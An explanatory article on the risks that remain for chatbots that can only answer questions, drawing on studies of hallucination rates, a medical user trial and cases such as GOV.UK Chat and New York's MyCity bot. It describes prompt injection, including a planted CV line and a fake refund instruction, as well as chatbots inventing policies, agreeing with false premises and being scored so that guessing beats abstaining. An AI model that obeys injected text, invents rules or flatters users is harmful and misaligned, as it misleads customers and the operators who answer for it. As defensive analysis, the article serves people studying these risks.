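# The risks that remain when a chatbot can only answer questions

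## What is a chatbot that only answers questions, and which risks are left?

An answer-only chatbot is an AI assistant whose only output is text shown to a person. It cannot issue a refund, change a record or send a message, because it is not connected to any system that does these things. Shops use these chatbots for customer service, such as explaining a returns policy, and public bodies use them to guide people through official information, such as the rules for childcare support. The company or public body that offers the chatbot to users is its operator. Operators usually pay a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a language model instead of building one, and add their own instructions and documents.

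Giving a chatbot no means to act is a protective measure, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. A chatbot that can only answer questions can still be wrong, make promises its operator never authorised, produce text that a manipulator wants, and disclose material the operator gave it.

Nobody has a full count of such chatbots. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of web pages for the traces that 17 ready-made chatbot plugins leave in a page's code. They found 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, a rise of about two thirds in eight months. Local governments, universities, charities and international airports ran some of them. The count includes some sites without a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, only 125 had one, and several of the others had run out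 of credit with the model provider. The count also misses some chatbots, because the researchers deliberately left out the larger customer-service platforms, such as Zendesk and Intercom, and a search for plugins cannot find chatbots that operators built themselves.

### One question, followed through

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is one of those home-built systems. It sits inside the GOV.UK phone app, which had 563,000 registered users in May 2026 (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). In the first weeks after its quiet release that March, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the official description of how the system works from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the tool takes no decisions or actions on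 a user's behalf.

Suppose a user asks how to apply for a UTR (the reference number that identifies a taxpayer), which is one of the department's own example questions. Ordinary software first checks the message for patterns such as an email address or a card number, and rejects the message if it finds one. A language model then sorts the message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for personal advice, or a question that published guidance can answer.

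The next step is retrieval, which means searching the operator's documents for relevant passages and adding them to the text the model will work from. The Government Digital Service has split roughly 100,000 web pages into about 700,000 passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a weighting scheme that then moves current and authoritative documents up the list.

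Next the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes an answer. The context starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which here direct the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and in GOV.UK style. It also includes the conversation so far, the new question, and the retrieved passages, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the system interprets each new question in the light of the user's previous messages, and that clearing an old chat before changing the subject makes the answers more accurate.

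The model uses all this to produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Another language model screens the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

The operator instructs the model to disregard what it learned in training and to use only the retrieved guidance. That instruction is just more text in the context. It makes answers from other sources less likely, but the software has no way to disable the training.

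### Instructions and data in one stream

Providers' interfaces label each message in the context with a role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for what the person typed, "assistant" for the chatbot's earlier replies, and "tool" for results from other software. The model receives these messages as one continuous sequence of tokens, including the role labels, rather than as separate inputs.

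Older systems also mixed data with commands, and they have largely fixed the problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers now send the command and the typed value separately, and the database engine never interprets the value as a command.

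Language models have no equivalent so far. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model does not distinguish data from instructions; it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than anything a user types, an arrangement they call the instruction hierarchy. This makes manipulation harder, but it is only a trained tendency, and David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

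Prompt injection exploits this gap in two ways. In direct prompt injection, a user's message makes the chatbot depart from the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the chatbot reads text from a third party and follows instructions in it. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's software will recommend an interview. On a shop's website, the instructions could be in a product review, if the operator lets the chatbot retrieve reviews. GOV.UK Chat draws only on pages that the government publishes, so outsiders have few ways to plant instructions there, though any user can still attempt direct injection.

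### The same message, with a refund tool and without

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyze a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders as well as answer questions. It files returns and cancels orders using tools, which are functions the model can call to do something outside the conversation.

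The model only produces text. When it has tools, some of that text can be a structured request containing a function name, an order number and an amount. A separate program detects such requests and carries them out in the order system. A customer could send this chatbot a message that looks like an instruction from the retailer to refund somebody else's order. If the manipulation succeeds, the model writes the request and the program issues the refund.

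If the same message is sent to a chatbot without tools and the manipulation succeeds just as well, the program outside the model can only display the output. The customer reads that the refund has gone through, but it hasn't, and the other customer's order is unchanged. The operator's problem is now a false sentence on a screen, and possibly a screenshot of it.

Manipulation is no less likely in the second case, but it can do less damage. David C's rule of thumb for systems with tools is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. With no tools connected, even a clever message can't cause that kind of damage. Leaving out tools also protects against accidents. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the risk list of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes the danger as a damaging action that follows from a faulty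 output, whatever caused the fault. For example, an honest but ambiguous question about a return could trigger an unwanted refund only if the chatbot had a refund tool.

The comparison is a little unfair because it assumes a badly built tool. The retailer could require customers to log in and have the order system reject any request about another person's order, which is roughly what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. OWASP also recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences. These checks work well if someone designs them properly and maintains them. Removing the tool appeals to small operators mostly because it avoids that work.

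Security practitioners have grown more worried about tools over the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

### Where answer-only stops

A chatbot that only answers questions can still use retrieval of the kind GOV.UK Chat uses, because the software searches a fixed body of documents and the search changes nothing.

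Order lookup falls outside this definition, although it too only reads data, because the model's output supplies the order number. A manipulated message can therefore influence whose record the system opens, and the answer may then contain a stranger's address. Web search falls outside for a related reason. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker can steer a chatbot with a search tool towards websites the attacker controls. Notifications are the clearest case, because they reach the operator's staff outside the conversation, and a manipulated one could contain a malicious link. The definition is rough, since it also excludes tools that pose little risk, such as one that looks up the price of a sofa.

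Whether a chatbot is answer-only depends on what its output can trigger, not on the label engineers use. The Government Digital Service describes the sorting step in GOV.UK Chat as "tool-calling", since the model picks a reply strategy from a preset list by the same technical mechanism that would call a refund function. But every strategy on the list ends in text for the user, so the chatbot is still answer-only. Conversely, a chatbot with no tools stops being answer-only if the operator feeds its answers into another program that acts on them, such as one that opens a complaint file whenever an answer mentions a complaint.

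By this standard, most website chatbots were probably answer-only in the spring of 2025. The most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues examined had introduced tools that February. By April, about 7,600 websites carried the plugin, and the researchers could identify 144 chatbots, around 2%, with tools switched on. Web search and appointment booking were the most common ready-made tools, and 42 of the chatbots used tools that the website's own developers had written. The share has very likely grown since, because the feature was only two months old. The Government Digital Service also says that it will experiment with "agentic AI", meaning systems that can carry out tasks, in GOV.UK Chat.

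A chatbot that only answers questions can still have effects outside the conversation, because people act on what they read. Their browsers may also act on the answer, for example by loading an image whose address appears in it.

### The four remaining risks

The four risks below all involve an operator who wants the chatbot to be honest. An operator might instead instruct the chatbot to steer customers against their own interests through fluent advice, a case that *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines. Taking away the chatbot's tools does not prevent this, but the cause is the operator's intentions rather than a failure in the chatbot.

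**Wrong answers** harm the user first. Some are hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as fact. Others repeat an outdated passage that the chatbot retrieved, or leave out an exception that applied to the user. A user who relies on a wrong answer may miss a deadline or fill in the wrong form. If they asked on behalf of a child or an elderly parent, the person harmed may never have seen the chatbot. DSIT lists inaccurate responses among the risks that remain for GOV.UK Chat even after the screening described above. Misinformation ranks only seventh in OWASP's 2026 list, up from ninth, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it is among the leading threats by recorded incidents. The OWASP ranking covers all kinds of applications built on language models, including those with tools, so it is at best a rough guide to the order of risks for a chatbot without them.

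**Unintended promises** are statements that the operator will do something, such as grant a discount, accept a late return or waive a fee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a car buyer who manipulates a chatbot into quoting a large discount, but a model can also misstate a refund policy to a customer who asked in good faith. The operator is harmed if it has to honour the promise, and the customer is harmed if it doesn't. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* lists incorrect recommendations as a liability risk even for the simplest chatbots.

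With **manipulated output**, the victim depends on who does the manipulating. A user who coaxes the chatbot into saying something absurd or offensive and posts a screenshot harms the operator's reputation, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack". If the text disparages a competitor or a named person, it harms that third party too. When an outsider plants the instructions through indirect injection, the victim is probably the user, who asked an innocent question and has no reason to distrust the reply. Manipulation can also cost the operator money, as when a stranger gets a shop's chatbot to write computer code. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users made 508 attempts during two pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

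**Context disclosure** means that a user gets the chatbot to reveal text the operator meant to keep in the background. If that text is the system prompt, the operator loses whatever it considered confidential there. Cisco observes that companies tend to regard their prompts as proprietary. If the text is a retrieved document, the disclosure may harm an employee or customer whose details were in it. The 2026 OWASP list places sensitive information disclosure second and hidden context exposure eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. To guard against the worst disclosures, the Government Digital Service excludes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data from its search index.

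## How often are its answers wrong, and why?

A chatbot can give a fluent but false answer to a customer's honest question, even with no attacker involved and no secret in its context. Published error rates for language models range from under 1% to over 80%. That range is too wide to give an operator one useful number, but much of it comes from differences between the tests rather than between the models.

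### Why a model states falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues offer a detailed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four worked at OpenAI at the time. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A provider first trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns spelling and grammar nearly perfectly because their patterns recur in almost every sentence. It also learns that a date belongs after "was born on", but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot learn the birthday of someone the text never mentions. It produces a date anyway, in a sentence as fluent as a true one.

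Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task: labelling a plausible statement as valid or false. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this labelling. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of possible false statements), and as false otherwise. The theorem then links the two tasks:

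error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in labelling) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities above the threshold, taken together, depart from the real frequencies. Both subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model that is systematically over- or underconfident predicts the training text less well. So where the model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it must write false ones fairly often.

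After pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of one-off observations in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

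Most questions customers ask a shop's chatbot are probably about facts that rarely appear in its training text, more like a person's birthday than a country's capital. A furniture retailer's returns period, for example, may appear on a single page, in an outdated version, or not at all. This is a good reason for operators to use retrieval instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

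The true error rate could be higher than the theorem's bound, because real training text contains errors, which models also reproduce. It could also be lower in a finished chatbot, because the bound applies only to a model straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

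### Why later training leaves some of the guessing in place

After pretraining, providers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate, which reduces false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist because of how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always scores better. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average minus 1.8 points, and guessing would beat abstaining only above 75% confidence. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

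The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9% (calculated from the published scores). Its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, because the safeguard discarded some correct guesses. The other three models showed the same pattern. Ranking the models by right answers alone would therefore place the versions with the safeguard lower.

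The experiment shows that accuracy rankings penalise caution, but not that any provider has left out a safeguard to improve its ranking. Providers may have other reasons to prefer models that answer, since a chatbot that keeps declining is annoying to use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, is more guarded than the paper's title. It says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing.

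Retrieval helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring argument also applies to models that use it. When the search finds nothing useful, the model must still guess or abstain, and its training has rewarded guessing.

### When the right document exists and the answer is still wrong

The search can miss the passage with the answer, which isn't always the one closest in meaning to the question. A customer who asks about sending back a wobbly table may need the page on faulty goods, but the page on ordinary returns may score higher. Or the software may have split a page so that the rule is in one passage and its exception in the next. In either case, the model has text on the right subject without the fact it needs.

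Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on questions about a set of documents. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document left out. The correct response was to say that the information was missing. The best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and the median model to about 25%.

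The search can also return two passages that disagree, typically an old and a new version of a rule. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found outdated answers when it put 15 personal finance questions to five free AI tools. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024, and ChatGPT referred the user to a pensions advice service that no longer exists. Those tools can search the open web, and the outdated facts may have come from old pages or from training. An operator with a fixed set of documents can cause the same problem by leaving last year's price list in the set with this year's.

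Even with the right passage in its context, a model may add a detail that the passage doesn't contain. Roig found that being good at extracting facts does little to prevent this. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions that a single document could settle, but invented answers to 53% of the questions about missing facts. The additions are often sensible guesses. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a test in which models analyse databases, a query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and some models added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could add a 30-day limit to a returns policy that has none, because many other policies have one.

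A correct rule applied to the wrong case is harder to notice. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools about a customer's rights when broadband is slower than promised. Three missed that only some providers have signed the voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty. ChatGPT also described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area. It is mandatory only for travellers who need a visa, which British residents don't. A user who followed a link to check either rule would find it. Only someone who knew the user's circumstances, or knew to ask about them, would spot the mistake.

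Finally, a chatbot may go along with a user's mistake. Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the limit on these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure. In *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions chosen because they tend to produce hallucinations, every model tested made errors on questions with a false premise, while plain factual questions produced the fewest errors.

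A chatbot is also more likely to answer wrongly when a user insists on a false claim. Models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Each time a customer repeats that the shop promised free delivery, the context contains more text that presents the promise as real. The chatbot's own mistakes also stay in the context. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test using multi-turn conversations, 16 of 299 incorrect references from GPT-5 (about 5%) reappeared in later turns. This suggests that simple repetition explains few later errors, although a model can also build on an earlier mistake without repeating it word for word.

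### What the tests have measured

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), an early Stanford study of chatbots with retrieval, tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 legal questions. It found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of the answers, which showed that retrieval alone did not make answers reliable, even in products for professionals. These rates are now mostly of historical interest because they describe 2024 products and the models available then.

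Roig's study is closer to how an answer-only chatbot works today, because the models used only the documents in their context. With 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 English words, most of the better models invented answers to between 5% and 7% of the questions about facts that weren't in the documents. When a single document contained the answer, the best models got about 2% of the questions wrong. At 200,000 tokens, all of the 11 models that Roig could test invented answers at least 10% of the time, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%. A chatbot that retrieves a few passages will rarely have that much text in its context, but one might if its operator pastes in every manual.

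These numbers warrant some caution. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Roig generated the documents from templates, which makes them tidier than most companies' files, and left out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median model's 25% rate applies only to questions whose answers are not in the documents. If one customer question in ten is of that kind, that rate adds about 2.5 wrong answers per hundred questions.

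Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has also tested the closed models. It gave each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, told it to summarise each one using only that text, and then used its own program to check the summaries for hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Summarising and answering a customer both require the model to stay within a given text, though they are different tasks.

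Tests of public assistants such as ChatGPT produce higher figures. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The EBU reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of the answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

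For an operator, the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems matter more than the 45% with a significant problem of any kind. The EBU and BBC identify sourcing, such as missing references or claims attributed to the wrong outlet, as the largest cause of significant problems. Gemini had a serious sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were below 25%. A chatbot that draws on one operator's documents has fewer sources to confuse, and a document such as a returns policy changes less often than the news.

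The questions in the two Which? tests are closer to what ordinary customers ask, but the tests don't produce error rates. In the 2025 test, experts marked 228 answers to 40 questions for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and the six tools scored between 55% and 71% overall. A correct answer could lose marks for being unclear, so a score of 71% doesn't mean 29% of the answers were wrong. The later test on personal finance gave separate marks for accuracy, from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini, but these are also average marks. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is fair. OpenAI replied that its own tests with web search switched on gave different results.

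### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

One OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, shows the problem well. In August 2025, Vectara listed it with a hallucination rate of 0.8%. In *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) the same model has a rate of 12.52%, about 16 times as high. Vectara was involved in both rankings. The older one used a small detection program to judge summaries of news and other texts. In the newer one a large language model does the judging, with examples that people have already marked for errors, and the tasks include question answering and turning data into text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for the change. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with the help of retrieval.)

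The error rate depends as much on what is counted as on who judges it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had errors in more than 10% of its summaries for Vectara, while in *Hunt Instead of Wait* about 4% of the model's findings contained something that the data didn't support. A summary makes many claims and counts as wrong if any one of them is false. If each summary made 20 claims, and each claim had a 0.5% chance of being false, nearly 10% of the summaries would contain an error.

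The choice of questions can matter even more. OpenAI's o3 gave false answers to more than 80% of the questions in *HalluScore*, but those questions are designed to trip up models, and few of a shop's customers ask questions like that. Tests also differ in how they treat refusals to answer. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports them separately, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult articles. An ordinary accuracy score counts a refusal as a failure.

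A ranking within one test is still useful, because the questions and the judge are the same for every model. But an operator can't compare 3.3% from one test with 20% from another and conclude that the second product is six times worse.

### Whether newer models err less or answer more

A model can answer a test question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. It can therefore get more answers right either by knowing more or by declining less often. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, before they added the safeguard, GPT-5 got about 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong, and declined the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and 30% wrong, and declined a third. Each model got a little under half of the questions it answered wrong, so on this evidence the main difference between them is how often they answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that they did not set up the experiment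 as a controlled comparison of models.

They report that on the same questions, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored slightly higher on accuracy than its successor, GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. For most operators that is an improvement, although the accuracy score doesn't show it.

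Error rates seem to have fallen over the longer term. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers about its own news stories in a study from February 2025, and in 37% of comparable answers in the later joint study. Kalai and colleagues also describe a substantial decline since the early models. But a new version of a model can be worse than the old one. In Roig's shortest test, DeepSeek's rate of invented answers fell from 26% to 6% between V3 and V3.1, while GLM's rose from 1% in version 4.5 to 7% in 4.6 and 16% in 4.7. In Vectara's results, Gemini 3 Pro had four times the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, despite being newer and more capable. An operator who switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that the error rate will stay the same or improve.

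### What a 2% error rate would cost

Estimating the money lost to wrong answers requires assumptions beyond the error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gives a wrong answer in 2% of them, or 200. A tenth of those users act on the wrong answer, and each of these 20 people loses £20, for instance by paying a needless delivery fee. The expected loss is £400 a day, or £146,000 a year. Users bear some of this loss and the operator bears the rest.

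Suppose that one in a thousand of the errors people act on is much more serious. For example, a user misses the deadline for a claim and loses £50,000.

| Type of error | Number acted on per day | Loss from each | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.98 | £20 | £399.60 |
| Rare and costly | 0.02 | £50,000 | £1,000.00 |
| Total | 20 | | £1,399.60 |

The error rate is still 2%, but the expected loss has more than tripled, and over 70% of it comes from an error that happens about once every 50 days. An average error rate doesn't show this because it counts all errors equally. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about scoring when they note that inventing a meaning for an acronym matters less than misstating how many people a lift can carry.

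The operator can estimate the ordinary part of the loss from a sample. If staff check 500 random conversations and find 10 wrong answers, the true rate probably lies between about 1% and 3.6%, which puts the ordinary loss between £190 and £730 a day. A sample of that size will almost certainly miss the costly error, which occurs in one conversation in 500,000. To be 95% confident that the error is rarer than that, staff would have to check about 1.5 million conversations and find none. A more practical method is to list the questions on which a mistake would be expensive and test those separately.

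Errors are also often spread unevenly, which the calculation doesn't account for. If an outdated returns policy is still in the search index, every customer who asks about returns may get the same wrong answer until someone removes the policy. Errors would then cost far more than the average on a few days and less on many others.

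## What happens when people act on a wrong answer?

A wrong answer does harm only when someone relies on it. How much harm it does depends on what the question was about, whether the reader can check the answer, and whether anyone can fix the consequences afterwards.

Suppose a council's chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a recycling centre. A resident drives there, finds the gate shut, reads the correct hours on the sign and comes back the next day. The mistake wastes an hour and some petrol, and the resident discovers it without trying.

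A wrong deadline is worse because people discover the mistake only after the real deadline has passed. Someone whose benefit has stopped asks how long they have to appeal, and the chatbot says three months when the limit is one. They find out when the office rejects their appeal. The decision letter probably gave the right date, but they may have asked the chatbot because the letter was hard to follow. If the office accepts appeals that are late for a good reason, they may still get the money, but after weeks without it.

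Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, that ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The customer could catch the error by reading the leaflet in the box or asking a pharmacist, but has little reason to check after getting a clear answer. The first sign of the error may be the bleeding, and correcting the answer then would not undo the harm.

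An operator can't identify the dangerous questions by subject alone, since a wrong answer about opening hours matters far more for an emergency dentist than for a recycling centre. Some errors that reach the news are mild. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave wrong prices for basic items, according to Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*. Shoppers normally see the real price before they pay, but someone who planned a tight weekly budget around Olive's prices could still have too little money.

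### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Most tests of language models assess only the model's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people did with those answers.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

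The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

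They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

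Some users left out relevant information when they described the scenario to the chatbot. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later.

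More information was lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of the suggestions were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to treat the chatbot's tone as evidence, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

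The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second user couldn't see the first user's conversation and had no sign that the advice was wrong.

The gap isn't entirely the users' fault. The models alone recommended the wrong course of action almost half the time, and Llama 3 was right in only 49% of cases. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse.

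The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are well behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The models alone already named a condition 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. A newer model would probably help more by asking about missing symptoms and making its main conclusion hard to overlook. Incomplete questions are likely to remain a problem after the trial's exact percentages are out of date.

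Incomplete questions are a problem outside medicine too. A customer who wants to return a sofa may not mention whether the shop made it to order, because they may not know that it matters. An operator that tests its chatbot only with complete, well-written questions is measuring something close to the top row of the table. Using a second model in place of the public isn't reliable either. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the human scores.

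The trial deliberately left out the fear and urgency of real illness. For people in distress, even advice that suits most readers can be harmful. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after a user reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. Many doctors give that advice to overweight patients, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The later evidence from Bean and colleagues is only indirect, because their volunteers were calm. Those volunteers still left out important details with the symptoms written out in front of them, so a frightened person may well leave out more, including the detail that makes ordinary advice unsafe.

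### New York's advice to business owners

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests the news site ran in 2024 with THE CITY, a local newsroom. The chatbot wrongly answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

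Another answer was that landlords do not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz noted that, according to the city's own website, such discrimination has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. A landlord could therefore have found the correct rule there.

But a landlord who would rather not take such tenants has little reason to question an answer that allows it, and neither does an employer who is told they can take workers' tips. The tenant and the waiter would lose out, and they never see the conversation, so they can't correct it. The employer can pay back the tips later, but by the time anyone notices the landlord's mistake, someone else may be living in the flat.

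City officials had been aware of the danger. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said of an Air Canada chatbot that misstated a refund rule, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). After the errors became public, a spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the site labelled the chatbot as a beta product and encouraged users to check its responses against the links provided. She added that it had already given thousands of people accurate answers, which may be true. The journalists' tests show that serious errors were easy to find, but not how common they were or how many owners followed the advice.

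The city improved some answers, added stronger disclaimers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. It kept the chatbot online for another 22 months. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup reported on 4 February that the city had taken it down, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone. The mayor presented the closure as a way to save money, although his team got the idea from the reporting on the errors.

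### When the operator is the only one who knows

New York's rules are public, but only a company can confirm its own policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription", as quoted by eWeek.

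Sam was an AI bot, and the rule did not exist. It was believable partly because software companies sometimes limit devices and the logouts were real. A user who tested the claim by opening Cursor on a second computer would have been logged out, which would have seemed to confirm the rule.

The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions (Goldman, *A customer support AI went rogue*, 2025). Michael Truell, a co-founder, then posted a correction on Reddit: "We have no such policy" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). He apologised and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

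Most users could easily undo the error, since they could go on using several machines. The company was worse off because it couldn't count on customers coming back after a correction. The number it lost is unknown, because the cancellations are users' own reports and the company didn't reply to Goldman. The damage came from Sam's emailed answer to a question, and the same answer in a website's chat window could have had much the same effect.

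A smaller case from July 2026 began with a human mistake. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, so the email implied that the price per roll would more than double, when the real increase was about 5%. When the customer wrote back to question this, the company's AI agent confirmed the higher price and apologised for the "unclear messaging".

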